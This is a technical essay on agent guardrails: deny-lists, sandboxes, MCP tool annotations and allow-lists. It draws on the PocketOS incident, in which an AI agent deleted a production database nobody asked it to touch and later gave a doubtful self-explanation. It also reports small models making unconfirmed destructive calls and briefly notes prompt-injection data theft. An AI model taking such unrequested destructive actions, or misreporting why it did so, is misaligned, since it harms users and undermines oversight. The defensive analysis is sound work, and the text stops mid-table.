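In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the employee, Abdelwahab, confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but he concedes that its process for creating them didn't make it obvious which one to choose. He also confirms that the API deleted the volume immediately and permanently, while users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

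The two sides describe the loss of the backups differently. Crane said Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the deletion destroyed them too. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" in Railway's interface. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Before the data was recovered, PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

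It is less clear why the agent made the call. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the separate environment where developers test changes. Landymore cautions in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis and is not wholly reliable. A language model can give a plausible but incorrect explanation of its earlier actions.

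Someone who saw only the request could have known that it would delete a volume. That was reason enough to stop the agent and ask questions, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the danger was invisible. But the reader could not have learned any of the following from the request:

- The volume contained the production database. The identifier is opaque, and a request to delete an empty test volume would have looked the same.
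- The deletion would affect the backups. According to Crane, this was stated only in Railway's documentation.
- It would take effect immediately. A reader who knew Railway only from its website might have expected 48 hours in which to undo it.
- The token was for managing domains but covered the whole account. An access token is a string of characters that doesn't reveal its purpose.
- Nobody had asked for the deletion. That was apparent only from the user's conversation with the agent.

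Railway's API could not identify the harm from the call either. Abdelwahab explains that it treated the request like one from any authenticated script because it could not distinguish the two. Railway could have used the volume's identifier to look up what the volume was for, but the API did not require that check before deleting it.

A reader could also have overestimated the damage. The request contained no sign of the off-site copies, so someone who knew about the immediate deletion and the linked backups would reasonably have concluded that the data was permanently lost.

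## Lists of dangerous commands and what they miss

A client with a deny-list blocks the listed commands or patterns, or holds them for approval, and allows everything else. Deny-lists suit the shell, the program that runs typed commands, because a shell command is a line of text and some of the most destructive ones are short and well known. Current agent products extend the idea to other tools in different ways, and their default settings often leave out third-party tools.

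### Patterns for shell commands

Hermes Agent, an agent program from the AI company Nous Research, has a typical list of dangerous commands. Before it runs a shell command, it compares the text with more than thirty patterns, which Nous Research's *Security* lists in a table. They include deleting a folder and its contents (`rm -r`), formatting a disk, dropping a database table and stopping a system service. Some patterns are fairly precise, such as one that matches a database command for deleting rows only if it has no `WHERE` clause, the part that limits the deletion to certain rows.

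The user's settings determine what happens after a match. In manual mode, Hermes asks the user to approve the command, and if nobody answers within five minutes, the command does not run. In the default mode, a second language model first approves low-risk commands, refuses clearly dangerous ones and leaves uncertain cases to the user. Users can also turn approvals off.

Hermes checks two stricter lists first. One is a short, fixed list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the entire file system, which Hermes refuses to run even if the user has turned approvals off or clicked "allow always". The other contains rules written by users. Nous Research gives the example `git push --force*`, which blocks forced pushes but allows ordinary ones. The asterisk stands for any further text. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a forced push can replace the history on a shared server,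 including colleagues' work.

Hermes checks each command in a line separately rather than searching the line as text, so a rule for `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator, also applies when `sudo` comes second in a chain. But Nous Research describes the user's deny rules as a policy for shell commands and recommends operating-system permissions and isolation for anyone who needs real containment.

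### Rules for tool names and arguments

Docker, the company known for its software containers, also makes an agent program. The rules in Docker's *Permissions* can cover any tool, and they can combine a tool's name with a pattern for one of its arguments:

```yaml
permissions:
  allow:
    - "read_*"
  ask:
    - "shell:cmd=git push*"
  deny:
    - "shell:cmd=sudo*"
    - "github_delete_*"
```

Docker's agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. A deny rule in the user's own settings therefore blocks a call even if a downloaded agent's configuration allows it.

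If no rule matches, the agent labels the call safe, destructive or unknown, then handles it according to the session's safety mode. In "balanced" mode, the agent runs safe calls and asks about the rest. In "restricted" mode, it refuses any call not labeled safe, and in "autonomous" mode, it runs everything. If nobody has chosen a mode, the agent runs read-only tools and asks about all others.

When a tool is on both an allow list and a deny list, whether it is blocked depends on which list takes precedence. Docker's agent blocks it. Hermes has a separate filter for each MCP server's tools, with an `include` list and an `exclude` list. According to Nous Research's *MCP Config Reference*, `include` takes precedence, so a user who lists `create_issue` in both leaves it available. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission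 prompts.

OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own computers and control through chat apps, uses sandbox settings to determine where tools run and a separate tool policy to determine which tools the agent has. Deny rules take priority in the tool policy. A pattern such as `outlook__*` covers every tool from a server called `outlook`.

### Whether the default lists cover third-party tools

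None of the three products checks third-party tool calls against a built-in list of dangerous commands. They differ in what they do instead.

| Product | Built-in check on shell commands | Does that check examine third-party tool calls? | Default for a third-party tool without annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | Patterns that trigger approval, and a few absolute blocks | No | Runs |
| Docker's agent | Sorts commands into safe, destructive and unknown | No | Asks the user |
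| OpenClaw | No deny-list; users can require commands to match an allow-list | No | Runs, in sessions that use Codex |

Hermes gives each MCP server the trust level "full" by default. According to Nous Research's *MCP (Model Context Protocol)*, Hermes prompts the user before a call to such a server only if the call would exceed a spending limit the user has set. If the user marks the server as "untrusted", Hermes prompts the user before every call to a tool that lacks a read-only annotation.

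Docker's built-in sorting of commands covers only its two tools for running them. For all other tools, the agent relies on annotations from the server's developer, and it treats a tool without annotations as unknown. By default, it would therefore ask the user about `wake_on_lan`, just as it would about a tool that adds an event to a calendar.

Unlike the others, OpenClaw doesn't start from a list of dangerous commands. Its *Permission modes* describes five settings, from refusing every command on the host computer to running them all without ordinary prompts. The three in between rely on an allow-list. Outside a sandbox, OpenClaw runs every command by default, according to its *Exec approvals*. The closest thing it has to a deny-list is a check, off by default, for commands that contain program code.

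These approvals apply only to commands on the host. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* lists separate checks for plugins and MCP tools. In sessions that run on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenClaw does not prompt the user about MCP tools by default, even those without annotations. A user can require a prompt for every call to a particular server. If the user then answers "Allow Always", OpenClaw may save a permission that covers that tool with any arguments, though an explicit "prompt" setting overrides it.

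### Five calls and a short list

These gaps in coverage are easy to fix, since a client could compare its list with every call to every tool. Suppose it applies the following list to the full text of each call, including the tool's name and arguments:

- Block `git push --force*` and `mkfs*` (formatting a disk).
- Ask about `rm -r*`, `*delete*` and `*drop table*`.
- Run everything else.

| Call | Matching entry | Verdict | What happens if it runs |
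|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r old-project` | `rm -r*` | Ask | A folder disappears |
| `git push --force origin main` | `git push --force*` | Block | A project's shared history changes, perhaps losing colleagues' work |
| `wake_on_lan(mac="11:22:33:44:55:66")` | None | Run | A queued job overwrites files on a shared drive |
| `activate_scene(scene_id=7)` | None | Run | A heater turns on in an empty room |
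| `trigger_webhook(hook_id="h-204")` | None | Run | A production deployment begins |

The list works as intended on the two shell commands but lets all three example calls through. It may also flag the wrong action, since deleting `old-project` is the least harmful of the five actions if the directory contains only temporary files that the agent can recreate.

### The argument from identical calls

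It may seem that the list just needs more entries. The case against any list of this kind has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A static rule, meaning a fixed pattern that a program applies to each call, gives a verdict that depends only on the call's text.
2. Two calls with identical text can have different effects, one harmful and one wanted, because the handler or the state of the world differs.
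3. Therefore the rule gives both calls the same verdict and is wrong about one of them.

How much this matters depends on how often a given text is harmful. Let *p* be the share of calls with that text that would do harm. A rule that runs them all is wrong in a share *p* of cases, and a rule that blocks them all is wrong in a share 1 − *p*. No static rule can have an error rate below the smaller of the two:

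minimum error rate = min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

Suppose the agent activates scene 7 on a hundred evenings, and on four of them the room with the heater is empty. A rule that allows the call misses all four cases, while a rule that blocks it prevents them but also refuses 96 calls that the user wanted. If an unattended heater does harm *L* on average and a wrongly refused call does harm *B*, blocking is better only if 4*L* is greater than 96*B*, which means *L* must be more than 24 times *B*. That may well be true of a heater that could start a fire, but it isn't true of a lamp.

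Asking the user to approve a call helps only if the user knows something that the call does not contain, such as whether anyone is in the room. Otherwise the user has to decide from the same text that the rule checks, and has to do so many times.

#### Could a client analyse the server's code?

The first premise would be false if the client could use more than the text. The client could analyse each server's handlers and keep different rules for different code. For example, it could use a program like Shi and colleagues' detector to find that a tool called `process_files` deletes files, and then add that tool to the list.

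This deals with much of the problem of differing handlers, at least for servers whose code is available. A remote server's code normally isn't available, and its developer can change a handler at any time without changing the tool's name or schema.

The objection fails when the difference is in the state of the world. The handler for `activate_scene` passes a number to the home-automation system whether or not anyone is in the room. To tell the two evenings apart, a program would have to look up what scene 7 controls and check whether the room is empty. A program could do that, but it would no longer be a static rule, because it would be checking the circumstances of each call.

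#### Aren't names usually informative?

The second premise is only that identical calls *can* have different effects, and this may be rare. There is decent evidence that names and descriptions are mostly reliable. Shi and colleagues' survey compared tools' descriptions with their code, and nearly nine in ten of the tools that had a description passed. In the PocketOS case, the request contained `volumeDelete`, so a rule for `*delete*` that covered such requests would have made the agent stop and ask.

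A static rule can also work when an argument contains the fact that matters. OpenClaw gives developers an example of a check that runs before a tool called `deploy_service`. If the `environment` argument is `production`, the check shows a critical warning and lets the user approve only that one call. For other environments, it shows a milder warning and also offers permanent approval.

The objection is correct for tools like these, where *p* is close to 0 or 1 for most texts. Some other tools could be redesigned so that it holds for them too. If the developer of `trigger_webhook` replaced the opaque `hook_id` with a readable destination and environment, a simple rule could catch the deployment, as long as those arguments were accurate.

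But an accurate name can indicate little about consequences, as with `wake_on_lan`. Most wake-up calls are probably harmless, so *p* is low and the sensible static rule is to allow them all, including the call that leads to the overwritten files.

#### Can't users extend the list?

Users can add an entry to the list for each harmful case. In Docker's format, the rule `activate_scene:scene_id=7` would block the scene that turns on the heater and leave all other scenes available. This helps if the user knows what scene 7 does and its settings rarely change. An entry added after an accident can also prevent an exact repetition.

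The new entry still can't tell evenings when the heater is wanted from evenings when the room is empty, because the text of the call is the same on both. It also goes out of date if someone moves the heater to scene 8, since it then blocks a harmless scene and allows the one with the heater.

Large servers make these lists harder to maintain. A server for Cloudflare in Nous Research's catalogue has about 3,300 tools. That is too many to review one at a time during installation, so Hermes installs the server with a prepared list of names and patterns to exclude. Every tool that doesn't match stays enabled, including tools that Cloudflare adds later, which the list's author could not have reviewed. MCP servers can also announce new tools while an agent is running, and Hermes then adds them automatically.

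A user could extend the list until it blocked everything unfamiliar, but it would then be an allow-list, with different costs.

### Why a sandbox does not contain remote effects

Some products rely on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks a process can reach. When Hermes runs shell commands in a Docker container, it doesn't check them against its usual list of dangerous patterns. Nous Research treats the container as the security boundary and reasons that destructive commands inside it can't harm the host computer. The container's default limits include one processor core, 5 GB of memory and 256 processes.

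This makes sense for `rm -r`, which can delete only files that the container can reach. It doesn't work for a forced push, which runs inside the container but replaces history on a server outside it. Hermes still applies the user's own deny rules in containers, so a user who has added `git push --force*` is protected, but the built-in patterns and the container don't provide that protection on their own.

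A call to a remote MCP server works in much the same way. Suppose the whole agent runs in a container and calls `activate_scene(scene_id=7)`:

1. The client sends a short message over the network, which the container permits.
2. The server, on another computer, runs the handler and uses its own credentials to contact the home-automation system.
3. The home-automation system switches on the heater.

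The container's limits on files, memory and processes apply to the agent, but the heater is outside the container and only the message leaves it. Andrea, in *What's missing from the --dangerously-skip-permissions safety playbook*, notes that a container has to let this traffic through for MCP to work. Andrea helped build a program that filters MCP traffic, and so has an interest in the argument, but it follows from how remote servers work. The container could block the server's address, but that would block every other scene along with the one that controls the heater.

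Running a local server in a sandbox helps more, because the sandbox limits what the handler can do to the computer. But to prevent the effect of `wake_on_lan`, the sandbox would have to block its packet from reaching the local network, which would make the tool useless.

A sandbox can still prevent some remote harm by keeping credentials away from the agent. In a sandbox that contained only the files for its task, PocketOS's agent would not have found the token it used to delete the database. This protection is weaker for MCP tools, because the server often holds the credentials and uses them whenever a valid call arrives.

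### Where deny-lists work well

Deny-lists are most useful when the text of a command is enough to show that it is harmful. Almost nobody wants an agent to wipe the file system it is running on, so a static rule against such commands makes few mistakes. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, even when a model has a plausible but mistaken explanation of why the command is necessary.

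That consistency is useful when people get tired of prompts. Nous Research's Hermes can search a user's past approvals and suggest commands to approve permanently, but it never suggests recursive deletions. Even if someone approves the deletion of a temporary folder a hundred times, Hermes won't suggest a general permission for `rm`.

A deny-list can also remove a whole tool. A user who never needs the agent to start computers can exclude `wake_on_lan` by name, and Hermes will then not offer it to the model. This works even if the user doesn't know about the queued job and the argument is opaque. Excluding tools this way would prevent all three example calls, but it would also prevent every harmless use of those tools. That matters little for a tool the user doesn't need, but the user in the example needed to wake a workstation to get a file from it.

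## Risk labels on tools

A deny-list works from the text of a call. With a risk label, someone who knows the tool, usually the developer who wrote its handler, describes in advance how its calls behave or how dangerous they are. A client can use the label even if the tool's name is new to it. MCP's annotations are risk labels.

### The four hints

Annotations entered the protocol with its revision of March 2025. Apart from a display name, they consist of four optional true-or-false values, which the specification calls hints. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations gives each hint's default and an example of what a client could do with it:

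| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | If true, skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something rather than only add to it | true | If true, show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | If true, retry a call that failed |
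| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with external people or systems | true | If true, check the result for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only if the tool is not read-only. The open-world hint is useful after a call as well as before it, because a result from outside may contain text that an attacker wrote for the model to read.

If a developer sets no hints, a client that follows the specification assumes that the tool changes things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outsiders. The client therefore treats a tool that only lists calendar events as being as dangerous as one that deletes them, until the developer adds hints.

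Most clients that use the hints use them to decide when to show an approval prompt. A company could also use them to block open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. But when the post appeared in March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by hint, and none displayed the hints in its approval prompts. The closest widely used feature was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had switched on. The post attributes the uneven uptake to a split between developers of autonomous agents, who find prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, and large companies, which want more annotations than MCP has.

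### How Codex decides when to ask

Codex uses the hints to decide which MCP calls need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool that its developer has marked as destructive, even if the developer has also marked it as read-only.

A change to Codex's code, *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)*, introduced this behaviour. After the change, the rule was:

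ask if destructive = true, or if (read-only = false and open-world = true)

A developer can set each hint to true, set it to false or leave it out. The rule responds only to values that the developer has set. Before the change, Codex showed a prompt only if the developer had explicitly set the read-only hint to false. A developer who marked a tool as destructive but left out the read-only hint, perhaps thinking it redundant, got no prompt.

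The revised rule still does not use the specification's defaults. If a developer sets no hints, neither half of the rule applies and Codex runs the call. If Codex filled in the defaults first, both halves would apply and it would ask for approval.

OpenAI may have changed this since. An independent guide to Codex gives mixed evidence. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, lists tools without annotations as running without a prompt under the `auto` setting, but also writes that Codex falls back on the specification's defaults, which would lead to a prompt. Docker's agent and Hermes also differ on whether tools without annotations trigger a prompt.

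The rule applies only under `auto`. With the `prompt` setting, Codex asks before every call. The `writes` setting, which OpenAI added in July 2026, lets a tool run unprompted only if its developer has marked it as read-only and not as destructive. Codex asks before running any other tool, including one without annotations, and the user can't save an approval for later calls. According to Zeng (2026), in *Configuration*, a setting for a single tool overrides the one for its server, and Codex uses `auto` if the user has set neither.

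Codex can also refuse calls outright based on hints. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a setting, `destructive_enabled = false`, that makes all of an app's tools with a destructive hint unavailable.

Calls to a tool labeled low-risk can skip automated review as well as the user's approval prompt. Users can have a second model handle approvals, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this model receives an MCP call only if the tool's annotations or the chosen setting already require approval.

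### Honest labels for the three example calls

The published `wake_on_lan` tool has no annotations. Suppose its developer decides to add them and tries to be accurate.

The read-only hint is easy to set. Waking a computer changes something, so the value is false. The destructive hint is harder because MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and waking a computer is neither. It removes nothing and adds nothing. A developer who thinks about the packet would probably choose false. Repeating the call is harmless, so the tool is idempotent. The open-world hint depends on how the developer reads "external". A developer of network utilities might well take it to mean outside the local network and set the hint to false:

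```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

If similar reasoning applies to the two invented tools, Codex would treat the three calls as follows. The `auto` column uses the rule from the code change.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | `auto` | `writes` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
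| `wake_on_lan` | false | false | true | false | Runs | Asks |
| `activate_scene` | false | false | true | false | Runs | Asks |
| `trigger_webhook` | false | true, to be safe | false | true | Asks | Asks |

Under `auto`, the workstation wakes and the heater turns on without a prompt, although none of the tools is mislabelled. Only the webhook triggers a prompt, and it would do so even if its developer had set the destructive hint to false, because the tool changes things and reaches an external system.

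Whether Codex prompts the user for approval before calling `wake_on_lan` depends on how the developer interprets "external". If it means any other machine, the open-world hint is true and Codex prompts the user. The destructive hint for `activate_scene` also depends on interpretation. A scene replaces the lamps' previous brightness, which is not strictly an additive change, so a developer who reads the hint literally could set it to true. Codex would then prompt the user for approval each time someone wanted to dim the lights.

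Even well-meaning developers can easily mislabel a tool. In a checklist for server developers, Vaughan marks a tool called `send_webhook` as idempotent, reasoning that sending the same webhook twice is safe. That may be true of a notification, but if the webhook starts a deployment, a client that relies on the label could retry after a timeout and start a second deployment. The checklist also marks a tool for deleting users as not idempotent, which is wrong by the usual definition because deleting a user twice leaves the same state as deleting them once.

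The `writes` setting would catch all three example calls, and it is the safer choice for users who can tolerate the prompts. But it treats the scene with the heater the same as a scene with one reading lamp, so the user has to tell them apart using a prompt that contains little more than a number.

### Whether to believe a stranger's label

A malicious developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal for annotations. He agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name, and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

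As a compromise, the specification describes all annotations as hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

What is at stake becomes clearer with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that an approval prompt costs the user *c*, that a harmful call costs *L*, and that a share *q* of the calls to tools marked as read-only are harmful after all. If the user would always spot the harmful calls when asked, which is generous to prompts, then skipping the prompt is worthwhile only if

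*q* < *c* / *L*.

If a prompt takes five seconds and a harmful call takes an hour to fix, *q* has to be below 1 in 720. A company that writes its own servers may be confident of that, but a user who has installed a stranger's server can't estimate *q* at all, because a dishonest developer can choose how often the label is false. Even with an honest developer, *q* can be above zero, because developers sometimes overlook an effect.

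The arithmetic applies to labels that mark a tool as safe, not to warnings, because a dishonest developer gains little by marking a harmless tool as destructive. A client can therefore act on a destructive hint from any server, as Codex does, and treat only read-only hints as unreliable. This answers part of Spahr-Summers's question, but users mostly want annotations to reduce the number of prompts. A client that ignores every read-only hint from unfamiliar servers has to ask about all their tools.

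The compromise also doesn't specify how a client should decide whether to trust a server. In practice, according to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust any server the user has installed. They therefore treat anyone who installs a collection of network utilities as having vouched for all of its labels, though the user probably hasn't looked at them.

A trustworthy developer won't deliberately mislabel a tool, but may not know all of its effects. For example, the developer of `activate_scene` may not know that a user's scene 7 includes a heater.

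### What developers actually declare

The hints are useful only if developers set them. To find out how many do, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It had 59,625 entries, covering 18,688 servers when only the latest version of each was kept. They excluded 9,454 servers that had no remote address, because listing those servers' tools would have meant running their software. They asked the remaining 9,234 for their tool definitions, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Nearly all the others failed to connect. The researchers collected definitions for 98,291 tools and did not call any of them.

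A single publisher, registered as `pipeworx-io`, accounts for 44,227 of these tools, or 45.0%. It sets all four hints on every one, so it changes the totals considerably:

| Share of tools with | All tools | Without this publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructive hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
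| A declaration that the tool is destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The right-hand column is a better guide to what developers in general do. The most common state for the other publishers' tools is to have no annotations, which is true of nearly half of them. Codex's treatment of missing hints therefore determines whether almost half of these tools run without an approval prompt.

The most common combination of hints in the full census is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world, which appears on 39.9% of tools. Trofimov and Novikov describe it as the template of one publisher, `pipeworx-io`, and the share falls to 7.3% without that publisher. Other developers seem to distinguish between their tools, since 76.7% of servers that have several tools and use at least one hint use more than one combination. But the distinctions are coarse, as the typical server gives about four-fifths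 of its tools the same combination.

Developers have set the destructive hint on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive hint, true or false, that a client could use. Stein classified 36% of published tools as action tools. The two collections differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most action tools have no explicit label for whether they are destructive.

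Destructive tools may not be rare, even though developers have declared only 3.1% of the tools in the census destructive. Under the specification's defaults, a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive, and a client that applied those defaults would have to treat at least 29% of the tools that way.

The census covers what developers declare, which may differ from what their tools do, and it counts a popular tool no more heavily than an unused one. The servers it leaves out may also differ from the rest. They include those on users' own computers, where tools like `wake_on_lan` probably mostly run, because a server needs access to the local network to broadcast the packet.

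### Whether a model acts on labels

Codex checks the labels in its own code, so the model doesn't need to understand them for Codex to prompt the user. A client could instead put the labels in the model's context and rely on the model to ask the user before a risky call. Experiments by Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that small models do this unreliably.

In their simulated world, EffectWorld, the model by default receives only a tool's name, description and parameters, not its effect type. It also receives written instructions to confirm anything irreversible first. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on tasks in the simulated office and tested it in the simulated online shop, which has 17 tools that never appeared in training. Buying, cancelling and refunding all require the user's confirmation.

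In the office, training worked very well. The original model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks, and the first fine-tuned version made none. In the shop, the fine-tuned models did worse than the original. The table shows how often each version made a destructive call there without the user's confirmation, over 547 tasks:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls |
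|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 7 |
| Fine-tuned, labels hidden | 83% | 24 |
| Fine-tuned, labels shown | 84% | 19 |
| Fine-tuned to decline when no tool fits | 74% | 64 |

The model had apparently learned to confirm calls to particular tools rather than to confirm destructive calls. In the version with visible labels, Kovalenko and Redchych tried to fix this by writing each tool's effect type and idempotence into its description, in the style of MCP annotations. They also renamed the tools in a third of the office training conversations so that the model couldn't simply associate the need for confirmation with a familiar name.

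The drop from 24 unconfirmed calls to 19 is small enough to be chance. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, which is more encouraging, but the model still made half its purchases without confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that they renamed too few tools. They changed the descriptions and names together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They also don't report how the original model behaves when it is given the labels, which would be the most direct test of labels alone.

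The last row of the table comes from a version trained to decline a request when the available tools are related to it but can't fulfil it. The version learned to do this well but became much worse at asking before making purchases, so training for one kind of restraint can evidently weaken another.

Three other small models followed the same pattern. Before fine-tuning, they each made one or two unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop; afterwards, they made 45, 6 and 39. The starting figures were low partly because the models did little at first, completing only 8% to 14% of the shop's tasks.

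The models in the experiments have at most four billion parameters, and each fine-tuned version in the table comes from a single training run. The much larger models in commercial agents may use labels better. Until someone demonstrates that, it seems wiser for a client to enforce the prompt in code, as Codex does, because a few lines can check a hint every time.

### Ratings by outsiders

If developers leave out labels or can't be trusted to write them, someone else can label the tools. Glama, for example, rates how well a description explains a tool. Other registries rate how dangerous the tool is. PolicyLayer, a company that offers a proxy for filtering agents' calls, lists more than 515,000 tools, including `wake_on_lan` from the Ikuai server. This tool does the same thing as the one in the first example call, though they are different tools.

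PolicyLayer puts the tool in its "Execute" category, for tools that trigger actions, and gives it a risk class of "High". The explanation below that rating describes the severity as medium, because the tool can wake devices but doesn't destroy data or move money. The entry doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the "High" rating may come from the category, since the page also states that Execute tools in general are high-risk. The text also seems partly generic, since it says the tool's effects depend on the arguments, although the entry lists no parameters.

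An outside rater doesn't need the developer's cooperation, can rate tools that have no annotations, and has no reason to hide what a particular tool does. But PolicyLayer benefits commercially if users believe that tools need filtering, so it is not a disinterested rater.

The larger problem is that an outsider usually knows less about the tool than the developer does, and no more about the user's equipment. PolicyLayer's reasoning is right for the packet but wrong for the workstation in the example, where waking the machine leads to data loss. PolicyLayer recommends limiting the rate of calls, for example to ten a minute. That limit would stop an agent from flooding a network with packets, but one packet is enough to make the workstation resume its queued job.

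The "High" rating would still be useful if a client asked the user before running any tool with that rating, because the user would at least get a chance to remember the job. But the client would also ask before running every other tool in the category, so the rating would have little more effect than the `writes` setting in Codex.

### One label for thirteen operations

A tool has one set of annotations, even if it can do many things. noBGP, a service that lets agents run commands and handle files on a user's computers, used to offer a tool called `file` with thirteen operations, which the agent selected through a parameter. According to noBGP's *MCP Reference*, the same annotations had to describe looking up a file's details, deleting a file and fetching something from the internet.

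No single set of hints fits all of the tool's operations. If the developer marks the tool as destructive, Codex asks for approval even when the agent is only checking a file's size, but a client may allow deletions without asking if the tool is marked as non-destructive. A careful developer labels the tool for its most harmful operation, and users then see so many prompts for harmless calls that they may stop reading them.

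noBGP's solution was to withdraw `file` from MCP and offer the operations as separate tools, such as `fs_stat`, `fs_delete` and `fs_fetch_url`. Each can have its own accurate hints. It also split its `command` tool, so that starting a command, reading its output, sending it input and signalling it are now four tools. One of the thirteen operations, which ran several others as a batch, has no equivalent in MCP any more. A tool for mixed batches would have brought back the original problem.

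Splitting tools has limits. noBGP's `command` can still run any command, from one that lists a folder to one that erases it, so its hints have to cover both. `fs_write` may create a new file or replace an existing one, so whether a call is additive depends on what is already there. Splitting also gives the model more tool definitions to choose from.

The developers of the two invented tools could take the same approach further by publishing one tool for each scene or webhook. `trigger_webhook` would become, say, `deploy_to_production` and `post_chat_message`, with different hints and much better names. That would deal with most of the danger in the third example call, as long as someone updated the tools whenever a webhook changed. A separate tool for the scene with the heater would have much the same limits as a deny-list entry for that scene.

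Splitting `wake_on_lan` into a separate tool for each computer would help little. The office workstation is safe to wake on most days, but a fixed label can't show that a job is waiting today.

### Proposals for richer labels

Several developers want to extend the vocabulary. Changes to MCP go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and in March 2026 Model Context Protocol listed five that concerned annotations:

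| Number | Proposal | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and sensitivity annotations | Draft |
| 1984 | Comprehensive annotations for governance and user experience | Draft |
| 1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal |
| 1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal |
| 1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal |

Vaughan reported that none of the proposals had become part of the specification by April. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Anthropic now discusses them. Its charter, also from Model Context Protocol, lists six proposals and still only the original four existing hints. The group can make recommendations, but any change to the specification must go through the SEP process.

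Several of the proposals are meant to help prevent data theft. The programmer Simon Willison has described a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: an agent can access private data, read text from untrusted sources, and send information out. An attacker who controls some of that text can then trick the model into leaking the data. Researchers demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The danger came from the combination, and labels for each ability would let a client notice when one session has all three. Preventing data theft is worthwhile, but it has little bearing on heaters and queued jobs.

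Trofimov and Novikov worked out what a tool would have to offer for an agent to avoid each of their eight anomalies, such as a way to look up whether a payment went through. They then checked whether a developer could declare each of these features with the four hints. The idempotent hint partly covers one of the eight, the means to prevent duplicates. A developer can use it to mark a call as safe to repeat, but not to supply an idempotency key or specify which argument takes one. None of the hints covers refunds and other compensations, or who can see an effect before it is final. A developer can explain such things in the tool's description, but a client would then have to learn each tool's conventions separately.

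MCP's maintainers have reasons to keep the set of annotations small. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of the governance proposal because he couldn't see how a client would behave differently after receiving the new annotations. The post makes this a test for every proposal and adds others, including whether a label is useful only if it is true. If so, developers should build the guarantee into the permissions or the software that runs the tool instead of using a hint.

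A company that runs both the client and the server can add its own risk labels without waiting for a new standard. Tool definitions have a `_meta` field for custom information, so the company could add an entry such as `com.example/starts-deployment` to a webhook tool and have its client ask for approval before using it. Other clients would ignore the entry.

The question on the group's agenda most relevant to the three example calls is whether to add runtime annotations, which, unlike fixed labels, could change from one call to the next to reflect the circumstances. When the agent wants to activate scene 7, a server with this feature might look up the scene, find the heater, check the room's motion sensor and mark that call as risky. It could do much the same for a webhook if it knew what the web address was connected to.

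Runtime annotations would be harder to provide for the workstation, however. Its queue is stored on the workstation itself, which is asleep, and its network card can't respond to queries about the queue until someone wakes the machine. The server could mark the call as risky only if the workstation, or a person, had recorded the unfinished job somewhere else beforehand.

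## Allow-lists and narrow permissions

With an allow-list, the client runs the calls on the list and blocks all others or holds them for approval. This reverses the default of a deny-list, so a tool that nobody has considered stays unavailable until someone decides that the agent needs it.

The principle is much older than AI agents. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea they credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. They argued that when someone leaves a needed entry off an allow-list, the system refuses a legitimate request and a user soon complains, whereas a dangerous entry missing from a deny-list lets the request through, and nobody may notice.

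For example, suppose a handler accepts a MAC address with either colons or hyphens. If a deny-list contains only `11:22:33:44:55:66`, a call with `11-22-33-44-55-66` gets through and wakes the workstation. If an allow-list contains only the first spelling, the same mismatch only causes the call to be refused, and the agent can correct it.

Another of the eight principles, "least privilege", is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it is relevant to the three example calls, which involve no attacker.

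### Permitting a server, a tool or particular arguments

A user can permit a whole server, a single tool, or a tool with particular arguments. The table applies each option to the three example calls, using invented server names.

| Permission for | Rule | What it still lets through |
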